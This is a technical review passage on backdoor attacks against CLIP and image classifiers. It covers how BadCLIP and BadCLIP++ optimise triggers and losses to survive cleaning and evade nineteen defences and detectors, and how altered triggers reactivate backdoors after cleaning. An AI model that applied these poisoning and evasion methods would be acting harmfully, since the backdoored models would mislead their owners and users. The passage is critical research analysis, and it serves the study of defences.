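A patch of random noise means nothing to a clean CLIP model, so poisoned training has to build the link to "banana" almost from scratch, and only the poisoned pairs support it. Fine-tuning on clean pairs removes that support and changes some of the weights the backdoor depends on. Liang and colleagues treat this as ordinary forgetting, in which a network loses an old task while learning a new one. They argue that forgetting is strongest when the clean and poisoned data pull the same embeddings in different directions.

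In these tests, ordinary fine-tuning on clean pairs lowered the attack success rate of a noise patch from 96.3% to 64.5%, and CleanCLIP lowered it to 17.1%. For SSBA, which hides a faint signal in each picture, ordinary fine-tuning alone lowered the rate from 50.3% to 3.8%.

With an ordinary backdoor, the poisoned model classified almost every picture carrying the noise patch as "banana" in zero-shot tests, yet a linear probe trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures assigned only 0.18% of them to that class. Both tests use the same image embeddings, so the patched pictures were close to the captions about bananas without being among the photographs of bananas. This is possible because a picture can approach a caption's direction from many sides. Clean training can correct how the model classifies such pictures without disturbing any real banana. Not all ordinary backdoors produce this separation.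 Bansal and colleagues, who poisoned their model from the start of training, found that a probe assigned most patched pictures to the target class.

### Placing the trigger among real bananas

BadCLIP closes that gap before any poisoning. The attacker freezes the weights of a clean copy of the model and adjusts the trigger until the model places pictures containing it near the target. The adjustment combines three aims.

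The first part of the loss pulls triggered pictures towards descriptions of bananas. If the trigger already resembles "banana" to the clean model, poisoning needs to change the weights only slightly, which leaves less to detect or to undo by cleaning. The second part pulls triggered pictures towards photographs of real bananas. The third pushes them away from unaltered pictures of other things, so a picture of a dog with the trigger moves away from other dog pictures as well as towards the banana pictures.

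The owner's clean data will contain images of real bananas with accurate captions, and training on those pairs keeps that region of the space matched to the word "banana". To break the backdoor, the model would have to learn to separate a dog with the trigger from a real banana, and no clean pair trains it to do that.

After CleanCLIP, BadCLIP still had an ASR of 89.6%. Liang and colleagues also tested its parts separately. The ASR was 74.5% with only the caption part and 65.2% with only the two image parts. It was 44.3% for a trigger from TrojVQA, an older attack that optimises its patch towards a single sentence about a banana. Closeness to the captions thus helps a good deal by itself, but combining both kinds of closeness works better than either alone.

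The linear probe assigned 99.1% of BadCLIP's triggered pictures to "banana" before cleaning and 66.4% after CleanCLIP. The later BadCLIP++ paper reports 76% for the same attack before cleaning and does not explain the difference. The choice of clean data mattered less. After CleanCLIP, the attack still succeeded on 87.2% of triggered pictures when the clean pairs came from SBU, another collection of captioned photographs, and the *Supplementary Material of "BadCLIP"* (2024) reports 80% for pairs from COCO.

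### What BadCLIP++ adds

BadCLIP gives a picture of a dog a caption about bananas, so a data filter that checks whether captions fit their pictures may catch the pair. In BadCLIP++, Liang and colleagues instead mix a phrase about the target into the original caption, and they use a trigger that looks like a QR code, which is common in photographs. The mixed captions make the pairs less conspicuous but badly weaken the attack. The rest of the method largely makes up for this.

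BadCLIP compares pictures individually, so it has little control over how the triggered pictures are spread out as a group. BadCLIP++ adds a loss that pulls them all towards their average, leaving few outlying pictures for clean training to pull away. A second loss moves the centre of this cluster towards the centre of the real banana photographs and stops once the two are close enough. BadCLIP++ still pulls triggered pictures towards captions in the same way as BadCLIP.

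Two further losses require control of the training run. The first, an alignment loss, keeps the triggered pictures close to their captions while the weights change. It should also bring the model to a flat region, where small changes to the weights hardly alter the loss. The second, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to weights that matter for ordinary performance. This protects clean accuracy and keeps the poisoned model near the original.

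Liang and colleagues added the components one after another:

| Version of the attack | ASR before cleaning | ASR after CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | 98.8% | 89.6% |
| BadCLIP with mixed captions | 63.2% | 24.0% |
| … and the centre loss | 84.3% | 55.1% |
| … and the compactness loss | 91.8% | 66.2% |
| … and a better choice of captions to poison | 98.9% | 81.1% |
| … and the alignment loss | 99.99% | 99.98% |
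| … and elastic weight consolidation | 99.99% | 99.98% |

The alignment loss raises the rate from 81.1% to 99.98%, but only someone who trains the model and then publishes it can use that loss. An attacker who can only place pairs on the web gets 81.1%, which is less than the older BadCLIP achieved, although the pairs are harder to filter out. The paper's discussion obscures this by giving 81.83% and 89.61% as the rates under ordinary fine-tuning and CleanCLIP respectively. In the table, both are rates under ordinary fine-tuning, and the matching CleanCLIP rates are 55.1% and 66.2%.

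### When clean training and the backdoor pull the same way

Liang and colleagues also offer a proof that such a backdoor persists. The gradient of a loss is the direction of weight change that raises the loss fastest, and a training step goes the opposite way. If the gradients of two losses have a positive inner product, a small enough training step on one also lowers the other. A backdoor whose gradient aligned in this way with that of clean training would therefore get stronger during cleaning. The *Supplementary Material of “BadCLIP”* assumed that the two gradients do not oppose each other, and the later paper derives this from the geometry.

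Consider the average embeddings of three groups of images in a batch: real bananas, clean images of other things, and triggered images. Define

$$
u=\bar v_{\text{banana}}-\bar v_{\text{other}},\qquad \Delta=\bar v_{\text{trig}}-\bar v_{\text{banana}}
$$

The length of *u*, written *m*, is the margin between bananas and everything else. The length of Δ is the distance from the triggered images to the real bananas, and the theorem requires it to be at most some small *ε*. The remaining ingredient is the matrix *G* = *JJ*ᵀ, where *J* describes how small changes to the weights move the embeddings. Let *c* be the largest eigenvalue of *G* divided by the smallest. If *c* is 1, the weights can move the embeddings equally easily in every direction; if it is large, some directions are much stiffer than others. The theorem states that

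$$
m>c\,\varepsilon\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \langle\nabla L_{\text{clean}},\nabla L_{\text{bd}}\rangle\geq 0
$$

where *L* with the subscript "bd" is the contrastive loss on triggered images paired with target captions. The encoders must also be smooth near the poisoned weights, and the smallest eigenvalue of *G* must be above zero.

If the margin is 0.8 and the triggered images are 0.1 away from the bananas, the condition holds when *c* is below 8. If *c* were 100, the triggered images would have to be within 0.008 of the bananas.

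In the proof, *u* is the direction of the clean gradient in embedding space, and *u* + Δ is the direction of the backdoor gradient. If Δ is short, the two gradients point in almost the same direction. Passing from embeddings to weights can distort the angle between them by an amount that depends on *c*, but the condition keeps the distortion too small to make them oppose each other.

The weak point is the choice of *u* and *u* + Δ. Liang and colleagues define them as "surrogate gradients" and do not derive them from the contrastive loss. The real gradient depends on every pair in the batch and on how badly the model currently fits each one. Most clean pairs have nothing to do with bananas, and many batches will contain no banana at all, which leaves *u* undefined. It is not surprising that images near the bananas benefit if clean training is assumed to push towards bananas. The paper's experiments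 test compactness, gradient direction and curvature, but not *c*, so it remains open whether the condition holds in a real model.

The most informative check compares the directions of the gradients. Liang and colleagues computed both gradients for 100,000 clean samples and their triggered counterparts, using only training steps at which the triggered images were already close to the bananas. The average cosine between the gradients was 0.035, an angle of 88 degrees. The cosine was positive in 75% of batches, whereas under the theorem's conditions it should never be negative. They attribute the negative cases mainly to batches with poorly separated rare categories. After fine-tuning on clean data, the average was 0.045 and the cosine was positive in 92% of batches.

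An angle of 88 degrees means that clean training and the backdoor hardly affect each other, at least to first order, and that may be enough for an attacker. The original BadCLIP had an average cosine of −0.001, with positive values in only 42% of batches, yet it kept 89.6% of its attacks after CleanCLIP. So a backdoor can survive cleaning well without aligned gradients. Measuring an ordinary noise patch the same way would show whether backdoors that fade have opposing gradients, but the comparison includes only BadCLIP and BadCLIP++.

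### How far the guarantee reaches

Non-opposing gradients protect the backdoor only if the steps are small, because the gradients change as the weights move. Liang and colleagues therefore bound the change in backdoor loss after one clean step:

$$
\Delta L_{\text{bd}}\leq-\eta\,\langle g_{\text{bd}},g_{\text{ft}}\rangle+\tfrac12\,\kappa\,\eta^2\,\lVert g_{\text{ft}}\rVert^2
$$

Here *g*<sub>bd</sub> and *g*<sub>ft</sub> are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean fine-tuning loss, *η* is the learning rate, and *κ* is an upper limit on the curvature of the backdoor loss along the step. A clean step changes the weights by −*η**g*<sub>ft</sub>, and the bound follows from a Taylor expansion. The bound's first term is the change in backdoor loss predicted by the slope at the starting point, and the second is the most that curvature can add.

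Take an inner product of 0.5, a curvature limit of 10 and a squared gradient length of 4. The bound becomes −0.5*η* + 20*η*².

| Learning rate | First term | Second term | Bound on the change in backdoor loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.005 | 0.002 | −0.003 |
| 0.025 | −0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0 |
| 0.05 | −0.025 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

At a learning rate of 0.01, the clean step is guaranteed to lower the backdoor loss by at least 0.003, so cleaning makes the backdoor slightly stronger. Above 0.025, the guarantee fails and the backdoor loss may rise or fall. If the inner product is negative, as in a quarter of the measured batches, there is no guarantee at any learning rate.

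In general, the guarantee ends at a learning rate of

$$
\eta^{*}=\frac{2\,\langle g_{\text{bd}},g_{\text{ft}}\rangle}{\kappa\,\lVert g_{\text{ft}}\rVert^2}
$$

The paper's measurements give a rough estimate of this limit for BadCLIP++. The largest curvature of the backdoor loss was 160,000, about half the value for BadCLIP, and the average cosine between the backdoor and clean gradients was 0.035. If the two gradients have the same length, the limit is about 0.0000004. The learning rate in the paper's cleaning experiments was 0.0000045, about ten times higher. The estimate would change if the backdoor gradient were much longer than the clean one, but a backdoor that already succeeds 99.99% of the time probably has a short gradient. The limit is therefore unlikely to explain why BadCLIP++ survived those experiments.

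A real cleaning run differs from the formula in other ways. Liang and colleagues cleaned their models with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so their steps differ from the one in the formula. CleanCLIP also adds losses that the theorem doesn't cover. With 100,000 pairs in batches of 64 and ten passes, cleaning takes about 15,600 steps, and the conditions would have to hold at each one.

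A lower loss doesn't necessarily mean a higher ASR either, since the average loss can fall while some images switch back to their correct category. The abstract describes the result as a "non-increasing upper bound on attack success rates". Taken literally, this would reassure the defender, because it would mean that the attack cannot become more successful. The proof actually limits how much the backdoor loss can rise.

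The theorem therefore covers only small local steps. It doesn't apply to PAR, which deliberately moves the model far from its poisoned state. PAR might still fail to remove BadCLIP++, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that.

### BadCLIP++ against nineteen defences

Liang and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder on 500,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions, of which 1,500 (0.3%) were poisoned. The target was "banana". The poisoned model had a clean accuracy of 58.9%, compared with 59.7% for the original.

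Eight of the nineteen defences tested try to prevent or remove the backdoor. Six of these are ordinary fine-tuning, the methods from the previous section, TSC and ABL. TSC retrains the model in two stages. ABL finds the image-caption pairs that match worst and uses them to weaken the backdoor.

UBT looks for suspicious pairs in the training data and briefly overtrains the model on them, which exaggerates whatever is unusual about them. It uses the exaggerated response to narrow down the suspicious pairs, then makes the model unlearn those that remain. SafeCLIP first trains the image and text encoders separately, then sorts the pairs into safe and risky ones. The model learns to match images with captions only from the safe pairs. SafeCLIP still trains each encoder on the images or captions from risky pairs, but separately, so that a false pair cannot link an image to the wrong caption.

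The table gives the ASR after each defence. The last column is the clean accuracy of the model with BadCLIP++.

| Defence | Noise patch | BadCLIP | BadCLIP++ | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 98.8% | 99.99% | 58.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 64.5% | 92.5% | 99.99% | 54.1% |
| CleanCLIP | 17.1% | 89.6% | 99.98% | 54.5% |
| CleanerCLIP | 38.8% | 1.6% | 96.32% | 53.2% |
| TSC | 93.9% | 96.6% | 99.99% | 55.5% |
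| ABL | 96.6% | 99.7% | 99.91% | 45.6% |
| UBT | 0.0% | 0.02% | 98.67% | 57.2% |
| RoCLIP | 91.1% | 90.1% | 97.05% | 57.0% |
| SafeCLIP | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.37% | 15.2% |

The results in the table do not support the abstract's claim that the ASR of BadCLIP++ "remains above 99.90%" under nineteen defences. Of the eight defences in the table, four left the ASR above 99.90%, three left it between 96% and 99%, and SafeCLIP removed the backdoor almost completely. The other eleven are detectors and filters, for which the paper reports detection rates but no ASR.

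SafeCLIP's success is hard to interpret because it also severely reduced the model's accuracy. Clean accuracy was only 20.9% even without an attack, so the damage comes mainly from the defence rather than BadCLIP++. SafeCLIP is meant for training a model from scratch, but Liang and colleagues ran it for ten passes, so their result doesn't reliably show how much accuracy a full training run with SafeCLIP would lose.

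UBT brought BadCLIP down to 0.02% but left BadCLIP++ at 98.67%. UBT has to find the poisoned pairs before it can unlearn them, and BadCLIP++ uses captions that still describe the picture, which probably makes its pairs much harder to find.

The CleanerCLIP result comes from a weaker version of the method than its inventors used. Xun and colleagues made additional captions for 3,000 images per pass when they tested it against BadCLIP, whereas Liang and colleagues made them for 200. The weaker version did worse than CleanCLIP against the plain noise patch, although Xun and colleagues had found that CleanerCLIP did better. BadCLIP++ might still survive the full version, but the 96.32% figure was measured only against the weaker one.

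The nineteen defenses tested against BadCLIP++ include neither PAR nor InverTune, which first tries to reconstruct the trigger. PAR was the strongest fine-tuning method in the tests by Singh and colleagues, so the most interesting open question about BadCLIP++ is whether it survives PAR.

#### Outside the classification test

After cleaning with CleanCLIP on pairs from COCO, a caption about the target ranked first for 96.6% of images with the BadCLIP++ trigger, compared with 58.9% for BadCLIP and under 2% for the other attacks. BadCLIP++ also transfers between models. Liang and colleagues prepared poisoned pairs with the ResNet-50 model and used them to poison a ViT-B/32, leaving out the losses that require control of training. A linear probe on the ViT-B/32 assigned 98.7% of triggered images to the target. Singh and colleagues had noted that BadCLIP needs access to the model it attacks,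 but access to a similar model is evidently enough.

The trigger also works when printed, though less reliably. Liang and colleagues printed it on stickers, put them on fruit, dishes and packaging, and photographed the objects with phones. The attack succeeded in 65% of cases, while BadCLIP's printed trigger never worked.

A backdoor that is hard to remove can also help a model's owner. Liang and colleagues used BadCLIP++ as a watermark, which lets the owner identify a copy of the model by querying it. With 1,500 marked pairs and a threshold that allows at most one false alarm in 10,000, the test detected 98.5% of triggered images. Running CleanCLIP on the model lowered this only to 97.1%.

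### Detection gets harder but does not stop working

An owner who cannot remove a backdoor may still try to detect it. DECREE, a detector for image encoders, searches for the smallest pattern that makes many different pictures produce similar embeddings. This pattern is usually smaller for a backdoored encoder than for a clean one. DECREE expresses its size as a fraction of the largest possible pattern and treats a value below 0.1 as a sign of a backdoor. In the 2024 tests by Liang and colleagues, the clean encoder scored 0.167, the encoder backdoored with Carlini and Terzis's attack scored 0.054, and the one backdoored with BadCLIP scored 0.136, which is above the threshold. BadCLIP's score fits the idea that a trigger that already resembles the target requires only small changes to the model.

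DECREE flagged 10% of the models poisoned with BadCLIP++. MM-BD and SEER, two other detectors that examine a finished model, flagged 30% and 20%, but they also flagged 10% of clean models. These rates are all multiples of ten, which suggests that about ten models were tested per attack, so the difference between 10% and 20% may be a single model.

Filters that inspect the training data did better. DAO, Huang and colleagues' method, caught 68.4% of the poisoned pairs, which would leave about 470 of the 1,500 in the training data. It caught 78.3% when the trigger was a noise patch. VDC, which uses a multimodal language model to check whether the picture and the caption agree, caught 58.2% but also flagged 29.4% of the clean data.

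PSBD flagged 0.3% of the poisoned samples and 50.4% of the clean ones. Liang and colleagues count this as near-total evasion, which it is if the owner discards the flagged samples. But flagging half of the samples at random would have caught about half of the poison, and discarding the samples PSBD left unflagged would have removed nearly all of it. An owner can't know in advance which group to discard, because PSBD flagged 94.2% of the poison when the trigger was a noise patch.

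The remaining detectors examine each image as it arrives. Liang and colleagues measured them by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a detector rates a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one, where 0.5 is chance. BDetCLIP, the best of the five on BadCLIP++, scored 0.75, down from 0.90 on BadCLIP and 0.95 on a noise patch. DeDe scored 0.63 on BadCLIP++, down from 0.95 on BadCLIP. They call the triggered images "nearly indistinguishable" from ordinary ones, which is too strong for a score of 0.75, although a detector that weak would cause many false alarms.

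A backdoor that survives in the weights may not survive changes to the image. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, find the parts of an image that most affect its embedding and paint over the suspicious ones. The attacks they test include BadCLIP, and they report attack success rates as low as 1.05% across the whole set.

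### The conflicting figures for BadCLIP

Experiments differ on how well BadCLIP survives CleanCLIP. Liang and colleagues measured an ASR of 89.6%, and Xun and colleagues found about 70%. The figure for the experiment by Singh and colleagues, 40.1%, is second-hand and needs checking against the PAR paper. The 89.6% also appears in the BadCLIP++ paper, apparently copied from Liang and colleagues. At least one row seems to have shifted in the copying. For SIG, the wave pattern, the later paper lists the earlier paper's no-defence rate under ordinary fine-tuning, and its ordinary fine-tuning rate under CleanCLIP.

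The most obvious difference is the amount of clean data. Singh and colleagues cleaned with 250,000 pairs and Liang and colleagues with 100,000. The *Supplementary Material of “BadCLIP”* gives only 10,000, which would make the cleaning much weaker, but that figure is probably a mistake. Bansal and colleagues had found that a noise patch survives much better when the clean set is that small, yet the noise patch in the BadCLIP experiments had a success rate of only 17.1% after cleaning.

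More clean data does not seem to fully explain the gap, however. CleanCLIP left the noise patch with an ASR of about 14% in the tests by Singh and colleagues, close to the 17.1% in the BadCLIP paper. Clean accuracy also fell by about 4.6 percentage points both for BadCLIP in one study and for the striped patch in the other. If one team had cleaned much harder, its ASR for the noise patch should have been much lower too. I therefore suspect the difference comes from the attacks, such as how close each team's optimised trigger came to the target, or how many pairs were poisoned (2,000 in 400,000 for one team and 1,500 in 500,000 for the other). The learning rate could also matter, since changing it shifted the striped patch's ASR by more than the gap between the two BadCLIP results.

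If the second-hand figure is right, all three teams nevertheless found that BadCLIP survives CleanCLIP much better than a noise patch does. The figures were 89.6% for BadCLIP and 17.1% for the patch in one study, about 70% and 1.9% in another, and 40.1% and about 14% in the third. That ordering is more reliable than any of the individual percentages.

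## Reactivating a backdoor after cleaning

The BadCLIP attacker has to plan for cleaning before it happens, but an attacker with an ordinary trigger can wait until the owner has cleaned the model and then change the trigger. Zhu and colleagues found in 2024 that this often works, because a cleaned model that ignores the original trigger may still respond to a slightly altered one. They concluded that the defences they tested leave backdoors dormant. Their experiments clearly show that the attack works, but it is less clear whether a surviving backdoor is the reason, since small changes to an image can also fool a model that never had one.

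### Searching close to the original trigger

Let *ξ* be the original trigger, Δ a change added to it, and *t* the target. The attacker looks for

$$
\min_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\leq\rho}\;\sum_{x}\ell\big(f(x_{\xi+\Delta}),\,t\big)
$$

where *f* is the cleaned model, *x* with the subscript *ξ* + Δ is an image carrying the altered trigger, and the loss *ℓ* is small when the model confidently picks the target. The sum runs over many images because the attacker wants a single change that works on all of them. The full version has a second term that penalises whichever other category scores highest.

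The bound *ρ* keeps the change small. Without it, a successful attack would not show that the backdoor had survived, since a large enough change could draw a banana into the picture. In most of the experiments, no pixel could change by more than 5% of its range, or about 13 of 255 brightness levels. The change can still cover the whole image, even if the original trigger was a small patch.

A white-box attacker can use the model's weights to compute how to change each pixel. A black-box attacker sees only the model's scores, so they try random changes to square regions of the image and keep the ones that lower the loss. A transfer attacker looks for one change that works on several models they have cleaned themselves, and has to guess roughly which defence the owner used. All three also need triggered images, which the person who designed the trigger can easily make.

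Zhu and colleagues first tested this on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, with seven backdoor attacks and six defences. After cleaning, the original trigger had an average ASR of 17%. The white-box search raised this to 94% and the black-box search to 60%. The black-box search was erratic. In one case it produced a trigger that worked 14% of the time, although the original trigger still worked 48% of the time.

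The transfer attack used a change prepared on models cleaned with the three weaker defences to attack models cleaned with the three stronger ones. It reached 81% against SAU, a defence based on adversarial training (training on images altered to fool the model), and 70% against FST, which resets the network's last layer. The seven figures for the remaining defence, FT-SAM, are identical to the white-box figures for another defence, so they were probably copied by mistake.

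### What the altered triggers did to CLIP

For CLIP, Zhu and colleagues poisoned 1,500 of 500,000 image-text pairs with "banana" as the target, then cleaned the model either by ordinary fine-tuning or with CleanCLIP. They assumed that the attacker doesn't know what the owner will use the model for, so they searched for the new trigger on image-text pairs and tested it on zero-shot ImageNet classification.

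| Trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning | … white-box | … transfer | CleanCLIP | … white-box | … transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 96.7% | 64.6% | 82.1% | 82.7% | 17.3% | 57.8% | 47.3% |
| Blended noise | 97.7% | 49.8% | 96.6% | 98.6% | 18.6% | 89.6% | 72.7% |
| Wave pattern (SIG) | 77.7% | 30.9% | 92.6% | 88.0% | 21.7% | 87.0% | 82.6% |
| TrojVQA | 98.2% | 82.1% | 97.1% | 97.5% | 49.8% | 87.4% | 78.3% |
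| Average | 92.57% | 56.84% | 92.08% | 91.71% | 26.84% | 80.46% | 70.19% |

If an owner measured an ASR of 27% after CleanCLIP, an attacker who had never queried the model would therefore reach about 70%. The average gains of 34.87 and 43.35 percentage points in the paper's text are for transfer attacks. The white-box gains are 35.2 and 53.6 points.

After ordinary fine-tuning, the transfer attack did slightly better than the white-box attack for three of the four triggers, even though a white-box attacker has strictly more information. Zhu and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning and CleanCLIP are so similar that a change prepared for one carries over to the other. This is plausible because CleanCLIP uses the same contrastive loss and adds a second one. A defence that changes the model less predictably might be harder to imitate. PAR is an obvious candidate, but the CLIP experiments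 cover only fine-tuning and CleanCLIP.

The wave pattern worked on 77.7% of images before any cleaning, but its altered version worked on 92.6% after fine-tuning and 87% after CleanCLIP. Just undoing the cleaning would not raise the rate above the original 77.7%, so either the search found a stronger trigger for the same backdoor, or the added change fooled the model by itself.

### Small changes also fool models without a backdoor

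Researchers have known for more than a decade that tiny, carefully chosen changes to an input can make an ordinary classifier choose almost any category. A fair test of reactivation should therefore also include the same search on a model that never had the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues did this for image classifiers, using four combinations of network and dataset.

| Network and dataset | White-box, never poisoned | White-box, cleaned | Black-box, never poisoned | Black-box, cleaned |
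|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 93.9% | 57.0% | 59.9% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8% | 71.0% | 14.0% | 40.8% |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB (traffic signs) | 53.3% | 67.1% | 50.9% | 61.8% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8% | 85.2% | 43.6% | 51.0% |
| Average | 61.72% | 79.31% | 41.37% | 53.40% |

The paper concludes that cleaned models are more fragile than never-poisoned ones, which is true on average, but most of the attack's success does not require a backdoor. In the white-box setting, the search reached its target on 62% of images in models that had no backdoor, and cleaned models were about 18 percentage points more vulnerable.

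Even that difference is partly due to models that the defences had failed to clean. On CIFAR-10, one of the six defences left four of the seven backdoors with an ASR of 97% or more, and another left an average ASR of 29%. The other four each brought the original trigger's average ASR below 7%, so "dormant" would be an informative description only for the models they cleaned. The published black-box success rates for those four defences average 58.5%, compared with 57% for never-poisoned models. After SAU the rate was 43%, so the cleaned classifier was harder to push towards the target than a never-poisoned one. The white-box gap for the same four defences was larger, at 92% for cleaned models against 85% for never-poisoned ones.

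The evidence that a backdoor survives cleaning is much stronger on Tiny ImageNet, where cleaned models are about 31 points more vulnerable in the white-box setting and 27 points more vulnerable in the black-box setting.

The comparison doesn't include CLIP, which leaves the main CLIP result without a baseline. If the same search reached 75% on a CLIP model that had never seen the trigger, the 80.46% after CleanCLIP would say very little about backdoors; if it reached 20%, most of the backdoor would have to be still there. (In the earlier example of the dog and the banana, what was left of the backdoor did most of the attacker's work.)

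The results for classifiers don't show which is more likely. Among the ResNet-18 models, the white-box rate on never-poisoned networks fell as the number of categories rose, from 85% with 10 categories to 53% with 43 and 40% with 200. ImageNet has 1,000, which suggests a low baseline for CLIP. But CLIP takes much larger images, so the same limit per pixel lets an attacker change far more pixels, which could raise the baseline.

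#### Telling a backdoor from an ordinary weakness

In their conference slides, Zhu and colleagues compare the altered trigger with an ordinary adversarial change that does not start from the trigger. They found that the altered trigger activates the network much as the original does, while the ordinary change activates it quite differently. Starting from the original trigger also made the search easier and faster, and the result held up better under random noise.

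This is more direct evidence than the success rate, but some of the similarity is expected because the altered trigger is the original trigger plus a small change, which makes the two images nearly the same. Showing that the similarity comes from the backdoor would require finding that it is weaker in a model that was never poisoned.

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, tried to solve the problem by defining what counts as using the backdoor. They averaged a classifier's internal features over clean images and over the same images with the trigger, and called the difference between the averages the backdoor direction. Their search starts from a clean image and rewards changes that both lead to the target and move the features in that direction. On CIFAR-10, a recent defence, BAN, had reduced the original trigger's success rate to between 8% and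 21%, but the new triggers succeeded 74% to 87% of the time. After an older defence, NAD, the original trigger succeeded 7% to 10% of the time and the new ones 63% to 85%.

The search rewards movement along the backdoor direction, so the alignment does not independently confirm that the backdoor remains. The direction also leads from ordinary images to images that the poisoned model assigns to the target. In any classifier, moving a cat's features towards the region for "dog" makes "dog" more likely, whether or not anyone planted a backdoor. Abad and colleagues checked that the original trigger does nothing to never-poisoned models, but that check did not include a search. Their limit on the change was also two and a half times as large as that of Zhu and colleagues, and they optimised the change separately for each image. Under those conditions, a standard attack that did not use the backdoor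 direction reached 94% to 100% success on their poisoned ResNet-18 models for CIFAR-10.

Min and colleagues, who also ran retuning experiments on cleaned classifiers, included a comparison with clean models in the query-based version of their attack. They train a small network to produce changes that succeed on the cleaned model, and penalize it when those changes also succeed on clean models. The attack should therefore exploit something that clean models mostly lack.

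The most extensive results for the query-based attack are in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, by Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), a different team with a similar name. Across ten backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, models cleaned with SAU had an average ASR of 10.8% with the original trigger and 45.7% with the query-based attack. For comparison, they also trained poisoned models on images with the real trigger and the correct labels, which a defender who knew the trigger could do. The query-based attack succeeded only 1.5% of the time on those models. This comparison is probably the best evidence that ordinary cleaning leaves part of a backdoor in an image classifier. For CLIP, they report results only for the retuning attack.

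### The backdoor existence coefficient

Zhu and colleagues also looked for the backdoor inside the network rather than in its outputs. Their backdoor existence coefficient measures how closely a cleaned model's internal response to triggered images resembles the poisoned model's. They calculate it in three steps.

To find the neurons that matter for the backdoor, they measure how much each neuron's activation in the poisoned model changes when the trigger is added to an image, and keep the neurons in each layer that change most. They then use the same neurons in the cleaned model and in a never-poisoned one.

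Second, they record these neurons' activations on a set of triggered images and compare the models with centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let *X* be a table with one row per image and one column per neuron in the first model, and *Y* the same for the second model, after subtracting each column's average. The products *K* = *XX*ᵀ and *L* = *YY*ᵀ contain one number for every pair of images, which is large if the model responds to the two images in a similar way. In its common linear form,

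$$
\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle K,L\rangle}{\lVert K\rVert\,\lVert L\rVert}
$$

where ⟨*K*, *L*⟩ multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the products, and ‖*K*‖ is the square root of ⟨*K*, *K*⟩. The result is 1 if both models see the same pattern of likenesses among the images and near 0 if the patterns are unrelated. Because CKA compares images with images, rotating or rescaling one model's activations does not change it. If there is only one neuron, CKA is simply the squared correlation between its activations in the two models.

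Third, they put the result on a scale from the never-poisoned model to the poisoned one. For layer *l*, let *S*ₗ be the CKA between the cleaned and the poisoned model, and *C*ₗ the CKA between the never-poisoned and the poisoned model. With *N* layers, the coefficient is

$$
\rho_{\mathrm{BEC}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S_l-C_l}{1-C_l}
$$

The 1 in the denominator is the poisoned model's similarity to itself. A cleaned model scores 1 if it is identical to the poisoned model, and 0 if it is no more similar to the poisoned model than the never-poisoned model is.

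Here is an invented example with three layers:

| Layer | Cleaned vs poisoned (*S*) | Never poisoned vs poisoned (*C*) | Scaled value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.56 / 0.80 = 0.7 |

The coefficient, which is the average of the last column, is 0.6. By this measure, the cleaned model is still closer to the poisoned model than to the never-poisoned one.

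The scaled value is unstable in the first layer. Early layers respond to edges and colours and are much alike in all three models, so the denominator is small. If the cleaned model's similarity in layer 1 were 0.85 instead of 0.95, the scaled value would be −0.5 and the coefficient would drop from 0.6 to 0.27. Zhu and colleagues give its range as 0 to 1, but Zhu, Wei and colleagues found that it can be negative. The latter group used only the last ten of their network's twenty layers and passed the result through an S-shaped function, which gives a never-poisoned model a score of 0.12 and the poisoned model 0.88. Their figures therefore can't be compared directly with the original ones.

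#### What a high coefficient means

On CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues found that the coefficient often stayed high when the ASR had fallen almost to zero. They take this as evidence that the backdoor is still present, but CKA does not account for two things that are important for a backdoor.

CKA does not measure how strong a response is. Suppose a neuron has activations of 7, 9, 8 and 12 on four triggered images in the poisoned model, and 0.7, 0.9, 0.8 and 1.2 after cleaning. Its response has fallen by 90%, but CKA is exactly 1. CKA also subtracts each neuron's average activation. Because every image in the comparison carries the trigger, this removes whatever the trigger adds equally to all of them, which may be most of the effect of a trigger that works on any image.

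The never-poisoned reference also comes from a separate training run, while the cleaned model is a modified copy of the poisoned one and will keep much of its behavior that is unrelated to the trigger. Even networks trained the same way on the same data differ internally, as the reference networks of Yong and colleagues did. Some of the coefficient may therefore reflect the cleaned model's shared origin with the poisoned one rather than the backdoor. Computing it again on images without the trigger, or for neurons that don't respond to the trigger, would show how much.

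The coefficient would be more convincing if it predicted which models are easy to attack. For each type of backdoor, Zhu and colleagues correlated it with the ASR of the white-box attack across the defences, and they describe the correlation as strong in most cases. With only six defences, a correlation has to be above about 0.8 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Zhu and colleagues also note that the defences with low coefficients tend to resemble adversarial training, which is designed to make a network harder to fool with any small change. Such defences could lower both the coefficient and the ASR without removing more of the backdoor, which would also produce a correlation.

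Later results by Zhu, Wei and colleagues allow a rough check with other attacks. ANP, a defence that prunes suspicious neurons, had a higher coefficient than SAU for all seven backdoors. But when they retuned the cleaned models on a few poisoned images, the backdoor came back more weakly after ANP in six of the seven cases. With a patch as the trigger, the ASR rose to only 3.6% after ANP, compared with 96.9% after SAU. For the query-based attack, the coefficient did better, ranking the two defences correctly in five of the seven cases. It may contain some information about what remains, but it does not reliably predict how easily the backdoor returns.

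An owner could not use this calculation for certification because it requires the poisoned model, images with the real trigger and a never-poisoned model of the same kind. An owner who had a never-poisoned model would have no reason to clean the poisoned one.

### Defending against an altered trigger

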